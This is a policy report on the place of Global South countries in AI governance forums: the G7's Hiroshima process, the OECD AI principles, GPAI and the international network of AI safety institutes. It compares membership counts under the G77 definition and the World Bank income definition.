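# Global South countries in the G7, the OECD and the network of AI safety institutes

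## What the forums are and how representation is counted

Since 2016 governments have been writing the first international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and setting up the first joint bodies to study it. Much of that work has taken place in four forums: the Group of Seven (G7), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) and, from 2024, a network of government institutes that test advanced AI systems. At the start, most or all members of each forum were wealthy countries. Most countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, often grouped together as the Global South, belonged to none of them.

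Ten founders launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on November 21, 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is usually described as the only one from the Global South. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* reports that several speakers took that view at the launch of a research network on AI safety in developing countries. Kenya's state broadcaster, KBC, made a narrower claim in *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, that Kenya was the only African country in the group. That is true however the Global South is defined. The wider claim depends on the definition, because Singapore, like Kenya, belongs to the Group of 77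 (G77), the developing countries' negotiating bloc at the United Nations. Two of the ten founders came from the Global South if it is defined by G77 membership, but only Kenya did if it is defined by national income.

### The four forums

The G7 is an informal group of industrialised democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their leaders meet once a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?* calls the European Union a "nonenumerated" member, meaning that it participates fully but is not counted among the seven. The group has no charter or secretariat, and according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France’s action in the G7* (2025), it has no "official members". Each year one country holds the presidency, hosts the summit, provides the resources and decides which outsiders to invite. There is therefore no accession procedure,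 and no body to which a country could apply. The existing leaders admit new members by agreement, as they did with Russia in 1998 before excluding it in 2014. Experts sometimes propose a larger group, though few of the candidates they name are developing countries. Kirton (2026) describes a plan by Victor Cha, John Hamre and John Ikenberry to add Australia, South Korea and perhaps Spain. An older proposal for a "D10" of democracies would have added India, Australia and South Korea.

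The OECD is a treaty organisation with 38 member countries, a permanent staff in Paris and a large set of committees. It can adopt decisions, which bind its members, and recommendations, such as its 2019 AI principles, which are not legally binding. Joining takes years. The OECD Council, where the member governments sit, opens discussions with a candidate and adopts a "roadmap" of terms by consensus. Committees then examine the candidate's laws and policies and recommend changes. Each committee sends the Council a formal opinion, and the Council makes the final decision, unanimously, on whether to invite the country. According to the OECD, there is no deadline because the pace depends on how quickly the candidate supplies information and acts on the recommendations.

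The OECD's framework for considering new members includes the aim of a "geographically representative membership", alongside concerns about the organisation's size and effectiveness. The OECD admitted eight countries between 2007 and 2021: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia. Three are Latin American and none is African. In January 2022 the OECD Council took the first step with six more candidates, including Argentina, Brazil and Peru. It later opened talks with Indonesia, again stating that an invitation to join would need a unanimous vote.

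GPAI brings governments together with experts from universities, companies and civil society to work on the responsible use of AI. It began in 2020 with fifteen founding members and combined with the OECD's own AI work in July 2024. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* puts its current membership at 46 countries plus the European Union. Any country may express interest at any time, but the existing members must agree by consensus to admit it.

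An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* explains that governments created these institutes to fill gaps left by legislation and companies' voluntary promises. The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ("the Network") are such institutes and similar government offices. In December 2025 the Network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* noted that other bodies had already removed "safety" from their names. The Network's founding statement contains no procedure for admitting new members. The founding members joined by invitation, and a US announcement in September 2024 confirmed Kenya as the last of the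 ten, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

### What each status allows

Besides becoming a member, a country can associate itself with a forum or its texts in five ways. These differ in whether they let a government attend meetings, speak, help draft texts, or block decisions.

| Status | In the room | Speaking | Drafting | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
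| Member: takes part in decisions by right | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, where decisions need consensus |
| Adherent: formally accepts an OECD recommendation | Not through this status alone | Not through this status alone | Not if it accepts a finished text | No |
| Signatory: endorses a declaration or statement | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | It can withhold only its own name |
| Observer: attends without a part in decisions | Yes | Yes | It can comment | No |
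| Guest: attends at the invitation of the year's G7 host | For part of a summit | In those sessions | No | No |
| Supporter: backs the G7's AI rules voluntarily | Not in the G7 | Not in the G7 | No | No |

The power to block decisions most clearly separates members from non-members. Article 6 in the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* gives each member one vote and requires the mutual agreement of all of them, so a single government can hold up the rest. By early December 2026, Croatia had completed its reviews in 21 of 25 OECD committees when its bid ran into a US-linked delay in the Trade Committee. Local media reported that Washington had blocked its entry by the end of the year. The economy minister, Ante Susnjar, played this down and attributed the delay to trade friction between the European Union and the United States, according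 to Xinhua's *Croatia says OECD bid remains on track despite procedural delay* (2026). If Susnjar is right, a candidate can do the required work and still be delayed by a dispute that has little to do with it. Brazil or Indonesia could face the same delay under these rules.

GPAI's consensus rule for admitting countries also favours small members, because Senegal's objection to a newcomer counts as much as that of the United States. The G7 has no formal vote, but disagreement among its leaders prevented a joint final communiqué at both the 2025 and 2026 summits.

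Guests have no such power, and they may not be invited back the next year. France invited Burkina Faso, Chile, Egypt and Rwanda to its 2019 summit, along with India, South Africa, Australia and the African Union Commission. Canada's 2025 list again included India, South Africa and Australia, but none of the other four countries. It also included Brazil, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Behram (2026), in *The Company They Keep*, interprets the guest list for the 2026 summit at Évian as a sign of the G7's own shifting priorities. That seems the right way to read such lists, since the host picks guests to suit its agenda. Most of the drafting is also finished before the guests arrive, because the leaders' envoys, known as sherpas, prepare the declarations at earlier meetings.

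Observers at GPAI's Plenary, which meets twice a year and approves the work programme, contribute to the discussion but take no part in decisions. They include business groups, trade unions, civil society and other international organisations. A country that has applied to join may also attend meetings while the members consider its application.

Adherents and supporters commit to a text, but this does not give them a place in the negotiations over it. Supporters commit to the guiding principles and code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 wrote in the Hiroshima AI Process. They belong to a Friends Group that formed after the G7 had written both documents.

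A country's signature on the Seoul Statement of May 2024, from which the Network grew, is a poor guide to its membership in the Network. Germany and Italy signed the statement but were not among the Network's founders. Kenya was a founder although it had not signed, according to the lists of signatories and founders in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), by the policy research group IAPS.

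### Who counts as the Global South

"Global South" is a loose term with no official list of countries. It usually covers Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the developing countries of Asia and Oceania. Counting requires a firmer definition, so this report uses two lists.

One list is the membership of the Group of 77 (G77), which 77 developing countries founded in 1964 and which now has 134 members. Its stated purpose is to help the countries of the South promote their collective economic interests and negotiate jointly within the UN system. The other list comes from the World Bank, which sorts economies each July into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high income by gross national income per person. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the current high-income threshold as $14,375 a year. By this test, a country in the regions just named belongs to the Global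 South if its income per person is below that threshold.

Fifteen countries and the European Union founded the Network, GPAI or both. Ten of the countries are high-income and outside the G77: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Slovenia, the United Kingdom and the United States. This report checks the other five individually against the UN climate secretariat's (UNFCCC) *List of Negotiating Groups* and the World Bank's income tables.

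| Country | In the G77 | World Bank income group | Founder of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Yes | Lower-middle | The Network |
| Singapore | Yes | High | The Network and GPAI |
| India | Yes | Lower-middle | GPAI |
| Mexico | No | Upper-middle | GPAI |
| South Korea | No | High | The Network and GPAI |

The Network had two founders from the Global South by the G77 test, Kenya and Singapore, and only Kenya by the income test. For GPAI, the total is two by either test, but the countries are India and Singapore by the G77 test and India and Mexico by the income test.

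Mexico and Singapore are hard to classify for opposite reasons. Mexico helped found the G77 and left after joining the OECD in 1994. Prensa Latina, the Cuban news agency, reported that the bloc's September 2023 summit in Havana adopted a declaration welcoming Mexico's willingness to take part again. But in its official note, which Prensa Latina also covered, Mexico promised only to study the group's agenda before asking to join its discussions. The G77 has one kind of membership and no observers or guests, so Mexico could not take a partial status. Mexico is still not on the climate secretariat's list. Singapore has stayed in the bloc despite its wealth, as have Chile and Costa Rica, which are high-income OECD members.

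Without a regional limit, the income test would also include Serbia and Ukraine. Countries can also change income group for reasons that have little to do with how their people live. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), Togo left the low-income group in July 2026 mainly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7%, which raised its income per head on paper. Jordan moved up after statisticians found that its economy was nearly 10% larger than previously estimated. Six countries changed group that month, but none was a founder of GPAI or the Network, so the table above does not change.

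The counts below follow the G77 list, which is the better basis for studying who takes part in negotiations because it shows which governments choose to bargain as developing countries. Its drawback is that Singapore counts in full despite its high income. The counts also use income as a check, which matters most when the issue is what a country can afford.

China needs separate treatment, although it meets both tests. It is on the climate secretariat's G77 list and in the upper-middle income group. Yet China does not regard itself as a member of the G77, and the bloc issues its statements in the name of "the Group of 77 and China". More important, China's absence from these forums has different causes. The G7 leaders mentioned Beijing dozens of times in their 2024 communiqué, almost always as an adversary, by the Council on Foreign Relations' reading. France seriously considered including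 China in the 2026 summit but in the end did not invite it. IAPS likewise treated China's inclusion as a separate question when the Network was forming. Counting China with Senegal or Peru would confuse excluding a rival with omitting countries that posed no such problem. China was not a founder of either body, so leaving it out of the count changes none of the figures above.

### A seat, a say and the means to use them

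Even an agreed count of members measures only one kind of representation, the formal right to take part, which anyone can check against a list. Influence over the agenda and the text is harder to see, and it varies a good deal among countries with equal seats. GPAI's proposals, for example, pass through a Steering Group before they reach the Plenary. The group's government members volunteer for the role and help shape the work programme between Plenary meetings. In the Network, the United States was the first chair, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

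A country can also help shape a text without a seat in any of these four forums. In 2025 Kenya negotiated on behalf of the G77 and China when the UN's 193 member states agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on its governance. Wanja, in *Kenya leads Global South to historic UN Consensus on AI Governance*, credits Kenyan diplomats with brokering the final consensus. The praise is probably generous, since Wanja wrote for the state broadcaster and quoted Kenyan officials almost exclusively. Still, speaking for 134 countries gave Kenya a role in the wording that few states of its size could have had alone. That route is much harder to use at the OECD or the G7. The G77 has chapters at UN offices and agencies and a related group at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, but none at either of those forums. A developing country that joins an OECD committee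 or a GPAI working group has no such bloc to speak for there.

The last sense of representation is having the staff and money to use a seat. GPAI asks new members for €20,000 a year and for proof that they can nominate people who know enough about AI to inform its work. Most governments will probably find it harder to provide the experts than the money. France planned seven ministerial tracks and almost 60 working groups for its G7 presidency in 2026, all of which need people to attend. Croatia has had to satisfy 26 OECD subcommittees as well as the 25 committees.

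Taking part in the Network requires technical capacity, because its plans include joint tests of advanced AI systems. The founders promised to share information and tools with countries "at all levels of development", but only "where appropriate". Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, represented the country at the launch, but a country also needs engineers and computing power to run the tests.

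## The OECD principles and the founding of GPAI, 2016 to 2022

### Japan's proposal and the Charlevoix vision

Japan brought AI to the G7 in April 2016, when the group's ministers for information and communications technology met in Takamatsu, their first such meeting in 21 years. The Japanese minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed that the G7 lead international discussions on non-binding guidelines for AI research and development. *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), by an official at her ministry, reports that Japan had circulated eight draft principles beforehand and that the other countries agreed to the plan. Two weeks before the meeting, The Japan Times (2016) reported that the principles would cover respect for human dignity and protection of privacy.

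Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2016) published the closing remarks as *G7 ICT Ministers’ Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference*. In them, Takaichi said the G7 "should lead the effort" to develop principles, together with the OECD, the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) and other international organisations. The ministers also mentioned developing countries, but as places that needed internet access, and set a goal of bringing another 1.5 billion people online by 2020. Andrus Ansip of the European Commission called the G7 members "like-minded countries" while arguing for free flows of data among them. Governments later used a similar idea to explain who should belong to GPAI.

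By July 2017 a group of experts advising Takaichi's ministry had expanded Japan's draft to nine principles for developers, including transparency, controllability, safety, privacy and accountability. That October the ministry and the OECD held a conference on AI in Paris, which helped bring the subject from the G7 to the OECD.

The G7 leaders issued their own text, the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), at their summit in Quebec on June 9. Several of its twelve commitments concern women and marginalised groups, and others deal with privacy, retraining and small businesses, but none is about developing countries. In the last one the leaders oppose forced technology transfer, "unjustified data localization requirements" and rules that make companies disclose their source code, which is a trade position aimed at other governments. Countries outside the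 G7 that wanted to keep their citizens' data at home, or to inspect the code of foreign systems, had an interest in this wording but did not help write it.

### Who drafted the OECD principles

The OECD's committee on digital policy agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group that would prepare principles on AI. National delegations and the OECD's advisory committees nominated the experts, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* by TUAC, the body that represents trade unions at the OECD. The group had more than 50 members and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's conclusions into a draft and approved it in March. The OECD Council adopted the text on May 22, 2019.

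The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its five principles are that AI should serve inclusive growth and well-being, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent and explainable, and be robust, secure and safe, and that those who build and run it should be accountable for it. Five further recommendations to governments cover research funding, the conditions that AI developers need, regulation, skills and jobs, and international cooperation.

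The OECD's published list of everyone in the expert group includes delegates from 23 countries and the European Commission. Twenty of the countries belonged to the OECD, which probably explains why the Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) counts 20 governments. The other three were Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The Global South had two delegations if it is defined by G77 membership, Singapore and the Emirates, both very rich countries. Mexico is the clearest case by the income test.

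Mexico had more influence than a head count suggests. Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner at its telecommunications regulator, co-led the subgroup on what AI is, and the definition of an "AI system" determines what the rest of the text covers. The Emirates' AI ministry hosted one of the group's meetings, but no African or South American government had a delegate. The AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind and the UN agency UNESCO each had an invited expert in the group.

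Forty-two countries adopted the principles on the first day: the OECD's 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (OECD, 2019). Six of the 42 were in the G77, Chile and the five Latin American countries outside the OECD. None was from Africa or developing Asia.

The six outside countries had no delegates in the expert group either. Some of them may have been able to comment later, when the committee worked on the draft, but by then the experts had settled its main ideas. Adherence then spread slowly. By December 2023, four and a half years after the adoption, the non-member adherents were Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine, according to the OECD (2024). Egypt was the only African adherent. Colombia and Costa Rica had become full OECD members by then.

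### The G20's endorsement

The principles reached the largest developing countries through the Group of Twenty (G20), which combines the G7 with other large economies. In June 2019, a month after the OECD vote, G20 leaders met in Osaka and welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles, which the OECD describes as drawn from its own Recommendation. Six G20 member countries had not adhered to the OECD text: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

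Russia had sent two people to the expert group. The other five had sent nobody, so they endorsed principles that came from a text they had not helped to draft. Because the G20 works by consensus, any of the five could have refused to agree or asked for changes. But the G20 started from wording that 42 governments, including most G20 members, had just approved, and reopening it would have been hard.

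The six countries endorsed principles similar to the OECD's at the G20 in Osaka, but none had become an OECD adherent by December 2023. They were full members of the G20, while adherent status would have given them no vote at the OECD. Their G20 endorsement therefore does not count as support for the OECD as the place to write AI rules.

### Why GPAI took two years to open

Canada and France wanted a permanent body as well as a set of principles. In the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), issued two days before the Charlevoix vision, they called for an international study group. That December, Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced a mandate for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Under the mandate, the panel would cover the field "in a global and comprehensive manner", with attention to cultural diversity. But it would write its reports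 at the request of its members, so a country outside it could not count on having its questions studied.

The founders took the UN's climate panel as their model, according to *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, WIRED, 2020). The comparison is weak on membership, because the climate panel is open to every UN member state, while the AI panel's sponsors recruited from the G7 outwards. By May 2019, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, India and the European Union had expressed interest, according to *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2019). India was the only developing country among them.

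The sponsors had planned to launch the panel at the G7's Biarritz summit in August 2019. At the start of 2020 it had a new name, the Global Partnership on AI, but was still not running, because the United States refused to join. Lynne Parker, its deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that the group could be "too heavy-handed" and might slow AI development. Parker also thought it would duplicate the OECD's work. France's digital minister, Cédric O, complained of "a common consensus but for one country".

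The United States reversed its position and joined GPAI in May 2020. *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020), an Associated Press report in the Inquirer, gives two reasons. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology chief, wanted democracies to set out shared principles against what he called Beijing's "twisting technology". The United States had also won changes to the group's scope during a year of negotiation. Kratsios said the Americans had worked hard to make clear that GPAI would not be "a standard-setting or policy-making body".

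The panel's sponsors had hoped to build international agreement on limiting some uses of AI, but they ended up with a body for research and practical projects. This was a large concession to the United States, which could obtain it because the others did not want to launch without it. Probably no developing country's absence would have delayed the launch.

India was in a better position than most Global South countries. While the United States stayed out, the other six G7 members and several interested countries met every two weeks to plan GPAI. India probably attended, given its early interest. If so, it helped design the partnership before the launch, although it had no part in drafting the OECD principles.

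The fifteen founders announced GPAI on June 15, 2020, in their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They committed to AI that respects human rights and "our shared democratic values, as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI". Neither India nor Singapore had adhered to that Recommendation when it came out in 2019, but both accepted it as the basis of GPAI.

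### From fifteen members to 29

GPAI grew in three rounds, each linked to its annual summit.

| Date | Joined | Members afterwards | Of these, in the G77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | The fifteen founders | 15 | India, Singapore |
| December 2020 | Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain | 19 | Brazil |
| November 2021 | Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Ireland, Israel, Sweden | 25 | None |
| November 2022 | Argentina, Senegal, Serbia, Türkiye | 29 | Argentina, Senegal |

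GPAI's first round of new members joined at a summit in Montreal on December 4, 2020, according to the Government of Poland's *Poland joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. The largest round joined at the Paris summit on November 11, 2021, when membership rose from 19 to 25. Al-Monitor's *Israel joins international artificial intelligence group* (2021) reported that Israel and four others joined, but the increase means that six must have. The last round appears to date from November 2022, though the evidence is thinner. Internet-in-a-Box's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, gives 29 members from that month's summit onwards, and GPAI's Council did meet in Tokyo that month.

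GPAI's 29 members were the European Union and 28 countries. Five of those countries were in the G77, compared with two of GPAI's 14 founding countries. The G77 share rose only from 14% to 18%, although the membership had almost doubled. The income test also gives five countries if Türkiye counts as European, with Mexico in place of Singapore. Senegal was the only African member, and no developing country in Asia had joined since India and Singapore at the start.

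Al-Monitor reported that four other applicants failed at the Paris summit, "at least for the moment". Nobody named them in public, so we cannot tell whether they were developing countries. But the rules for applicants are known, and they favoured some kinds of country over others.

GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) says that membership was open to all countries, "including emerging and developing countries". An applicant had to send a letter signed by a minister or an ambassador and endorse the values in the OECD Recommendation. Countries that had not adhered to the Recommendation could instead endorse a list of principles attached to GPAI's terms of reference. The existing members then considered the applicant's commitment to those values, its record in promoting responsible AI at home and abroad, and the expertise of AI specialists in its region.

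The last of these is the most awkward for poorer countries. A government might want to join precisely because it has few specialists and hopes to learn from those who have more, but its lack of expertise counted against it. The OECD has published a shortlist of indexes that a GPAI committee suggested for judging candidates. It includes the Government AI Readiness Index, the Freedom House score for political freedom and the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. The two political indexes are reasonable choices for a group that defines itself by democratic values, but a readiness index mostly favours countries that are already well equipped.

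A new member needed two-thirds of the votes in GPAI's Council, so one hostile government could not keep a country out. GPAI later moved to consensus, which let a single member block an applicant.

### Who ran the partnership

Ministers or their deputies from every member sat on the Council, which set GPAI's direction and made the final decision on all important matters, including admissions. All countries were equal on the Council. A smaller Steering Committee did most of the preparation. It carried out the Council's wishes, wrote the work plans, set up working groups and assessed applications. Six of its seats went to people from outside government, and by 2022 GPAI's 29 members shared the five government seats.

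According to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, President Emmanuel Macron of France had announced GPAI's supporting offices in October 2019. The OECD hosted the secretariat in Paris. A centre of expertise in Montreal supported the working groups on responsible AI and data governance, and another in Paris, run by the French research institute Inria, supported those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. A third centre opened later in Tokyo. All these offices were in G7 countries, so the staff who managed GPAI's projects day to day worked for institutions there.

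Experts acting independently of their governments did GPAI's research. Each member could nominate up to three, according to IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, and from 2021 individuals could also nominate themselves. The first working group on responsible AI had 30 experts from 17 countries in late 2020, according to GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report*. Two were in India, two in Mexico, one in Singapore and one in Argentina, which did not become a member for another two years. None was in Africa.

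GPAI charged no fixed fee in these years and relied mainly on voluntary contributions, but taking part still cost money. Governments had to pay for their officials' travel. Experts worked six to eight hours a month without pay and covered their own trips unless a government or employer helped, which was easier for a professor at a well-funded university than for one in Dakar.

India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer* reported that UNESCO became an observer in December 2020, with a place on the Council and the Steering Committee. UNESCO could also recommend experts for the working groups. This linked GPAI to an organisation that almost every developing country belongs to, but it did not give those countries a vote, and UNESCO's staff could hardly negotiate for about 190 governments.

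India held the most senior position of any developing country in the original GPAI. The GPAI website lists it as lead chair for 2024, with Japan as the outgoing chair and Serbia as the incoming one. India used the post to press for wider membership. The partnership's New Delhi Declaration called for "pursuing a diverse membership", according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The chair could put the issue on the agenda, but acting on it was up to the members, who numbered 29 when GPAI announced in 2024 that it would combine with the OECD's AI work.

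### Speed against legitimacy

Defenders of starting with a small group usually argue that countries with similar views can agree faster, and the OECD principles support this argument. The Council voted on them only eight months after the expert group first met. UNESCO's universal text took much longer. Its expert group began work around the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and its member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021, two and a half years after the OECD adopted its principles.

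GPAI does not support the same argument well. It launched two years after it was first announced because of a dispute inside the G7, in which the excluded countries played no part. Groups with broad membership were not always slow, either. The G20, which includes China, India and Russia, took up the OECD's ideas within weeks. Endorsing principles is easier than writing them, but the comparison suggests that a finished draft does more than a shared outlook to help governments agree quickly.

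Moving quickly also puts countries that join later at a disadvantage, because later agreements build on the first text. The G20 based its principles on the OECD's, and every applicant to GPAI then had to accept the values in the OECD principles. Kay Mathiesen, a specialist in computer ethics at Northeastern University, said in the Associated Press report that American technology companies might have had to follow any rules the rest of the G7 made, even if Washington had stayed out, because they operate worldwide. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a country that imports its AI systems and has no large companies to lobby for it.

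This objection has limits. The OECD text is non-binding and general enough for most governments to accept, and GPAI had no power to set standards. Lele and Pradhan (2026), writing for an Indian defence research institute in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, observe that most of Africa and the Asia-Pacific do not adhere to the OECD principles. They add that GPAI narrowed the reach of its own norms by excluding China. Developing countries were also writing their own texts. Smart Africa, an alliance of African heads of state, released an AI blueprint for the continent in 2021. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that AI governance will come from several overlapping institutions. If that is right, no early text will set the rules for everyone.

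UNESCO's Recommendation gives some idea of what a wider group might have added. Lele and Pradhan note its chapter on gender and its call to preserve culture, traditional knowledge and languages in AI systems. The G7 had covered gender at Charlevoix, but not these other subjects. Language matters a great deal in countries where most people speak one that AI companies have little data for. Yet Lele and Pradhan also criticise the UNESCO text for including too little of the Global South, for lacking any means of enforcement and for the absence of the United States, which had left UNESCO. Every developing country in UNESCO had a vote on the text, but this did not ensure that they shaped it or that anyone would carry it out.

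The case for a small group is weakest as a reason for not including more countries in the 2018 drafting. The OECD's experts already included delegates from Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, so OECD membership was not a requirement, and Russia's presence makes it hard to argue that shared democratic values were. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica and Peru were willing to adopt the finished principles on the first day. Adding a delegate from each to a group of more than 50 people would hardly have slowed the work.

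## The G7's Hiroshima process, its guests and its supporters, 2023 to 2026

The G7 involved fewer countries in writing its next set of AI rules than the OECD had in writing its principles. The work began at the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release. The leaders told their ministers to discuss how to govern generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. Japan held the G7 presidency and led the talks, which became known as the Hiroshima AI Process. Within two years more than fifty governments had endorsed the results, including many from the Global South, but governments outside the G7 had very little part in writing them.

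### What the G7 agreed, and with whom

*ICT国際戦略の推進* (2026), a chapter of an annual white paper by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes intensive G7 discussions from May 2023. Digital ministers agreed on interim results in September and a full package on December 1, and the leaders approved it five days later. The package consists of an OECD report on generative AI, guiding principles, a code of conduct and plans for joint projects.

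The guiding principles have two versions, one for developers of advanced AI systems and a broader one for everybody involved with AI. The code of conduct is for developers only and sets out eleven voluntary actions. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide by the American policy group CAIDP, summarises them. Developers should identify risks, watch for weaknesses after release, report publicly, share information, manage risk through clear policies, secure their systems, help users recognise AI-made content, invest in safety research, support technical standards and protect the data they use. The remaining action, building AI to address global challenges, comes closest to the usual concerns of poorer countries.

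The leaders published the code and the developers' principles on October 30, 2023. In the same statement, the G7 (2023) instructed its ministers to consult governments, academics, civil society and companies beyond the group, "including developing and emerging economies". The code was already finished, but outside comments could still affect the principles for everyone involved with AI, which the ministers completed a month later. That left governments such as Kenya's or Indonesia's very little time to study a draft and reply.

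Japan had done some outreach earlier in October, when it hosted the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, told a special session on AI that Japan would lead in making rules that could benefit the whole world, including the Global South. The communications minister, Junji Suzuki, described the state of the draft principles and code. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, panellists from governments outside the G7, companies, universities and international organisations expressed support and high hopes. The white paper mentions no change that the G7 made as a result.

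The other possible route was GPAI, because the G7 leaders had asked their ministers to work with it and the OECD. Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal and Singapore were GPAI members in 2023 and may have been able to comment there, but only as advisers on a text that other governments were negotiating.

### The reporting framework

Under Italy's presidency in March 2024, the G7 ministers agreed to create a reporting framework to show whether companies were following the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations in 10 countries, and the G7 members settled the final version in December. The framework opened in February 2025. Developers describe, for example, how they classify risks and whether users can identify AI-generated content. They must answer every question and report once a year, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

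The framework is also open only to organisations in an OECD member, a GPAI member or a country that adheres to the OECD's AI principles, according to *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025), a briefing by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for a Japanese panel on AI governance. A government's support for the Hiroshima process is not enough to qualify its country's organisations. Based on those groups' membership at the end of 2023, the rule would have excluded developers in Kenya, Nigeria, Thailand and Viet Nam, all of which later supported the process. Some of these countries may have qualified since, but the rule is hard to defend for a code that the G7 wants the whole world to use.

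By November 2025 the OECD had published reports from 24 organisations. Nine were Japanese and seven American, and the rest came from Canada, Denmark, Germany, Israel, Romania and South Korea. One was a South Korean school, Fayston Preparatory School. None was in a G77 country. The Indian technology company Infosys became the first from that group to report soon afterwards, according to *広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告* (2026) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. That brought the total to 25, and it was still 25 in May 2026 by CAIDP's count.

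### Who joined the Friends Group

Kishida launched the Friends Group with 49 countries and regions at an OECD ministerial meeting in Paris on May 2, 2024. Newsday reported that he did not name any of them in the speech. They can be identified from two later documents by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, using the membership list in *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) and the joining dates in *News & Updates*. The founders were the European Union and 48 countries, 36 of which belonged to the OECD. Nine were in the G77: Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, India, Laos, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. No founder was African, although Kenya joined twelve days later.

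| Date | Countries and regions | New since the previous date | In the G77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2, 2024 | 49 | The founders | 9 |
| December 2, 2024 | 55 | Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia, Viet Nam | 14 |
| October 29, 2025 | 58 | Malaysia, Indonesia, Egypt | 17 |
| November 2025 | 59 | Switzerland | 17 |
| February 16, 2026 | 62 | Philippines, Senegal, Peru | 20 |
| March 16, 2026 | 66 | Four others | At least 20 |

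Kazakhstan is probably one of the last four. Safin reports in *Japan noted Kazakhstan’s strong potential in the field of AI* that, at a 2026 meeting, Japan's communications minister welcomed the country's participation.

Of the 13 countries that joined the Friends Group between its launch and mid-February 2026, eleven were developing countries in the G77, and the bloc's share of the group rose from 19% to 33%. GPAI's expansion from 2020 to 2022 had barely changed the G77's share of its members. Classifying countries by income instead of G77 membership lowers the Friends Group's count of developing countries from 20 to about 16, because it excludes high-income Brunei, Chile, Costa Rica, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates and adds Mexico.

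The next table sorts the G77 supporters by region. The middle column comes from the official list of October 29, 2025, and the last column adds those that had joined by February 16, 2026.

| Region | On the October 2025 list | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria | Senegal |
| Latin America | Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica | Peru |
| Southeast Asia | Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Viet Nam | Philippines |
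| South Asia | India | None |
| Middle East | United Arab Emirates | None |

Nine of the 11 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had joined, but only four of Africa's 54 countries and no Caribbean or Pacific island states had done so. The largest countries absent in mid-February 2026 included China, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia. South Africa had an indirect link through one of its companies, Impact AI, which belonged to the Partners' Community, a group of companies and organisations that helps the supporting governments.

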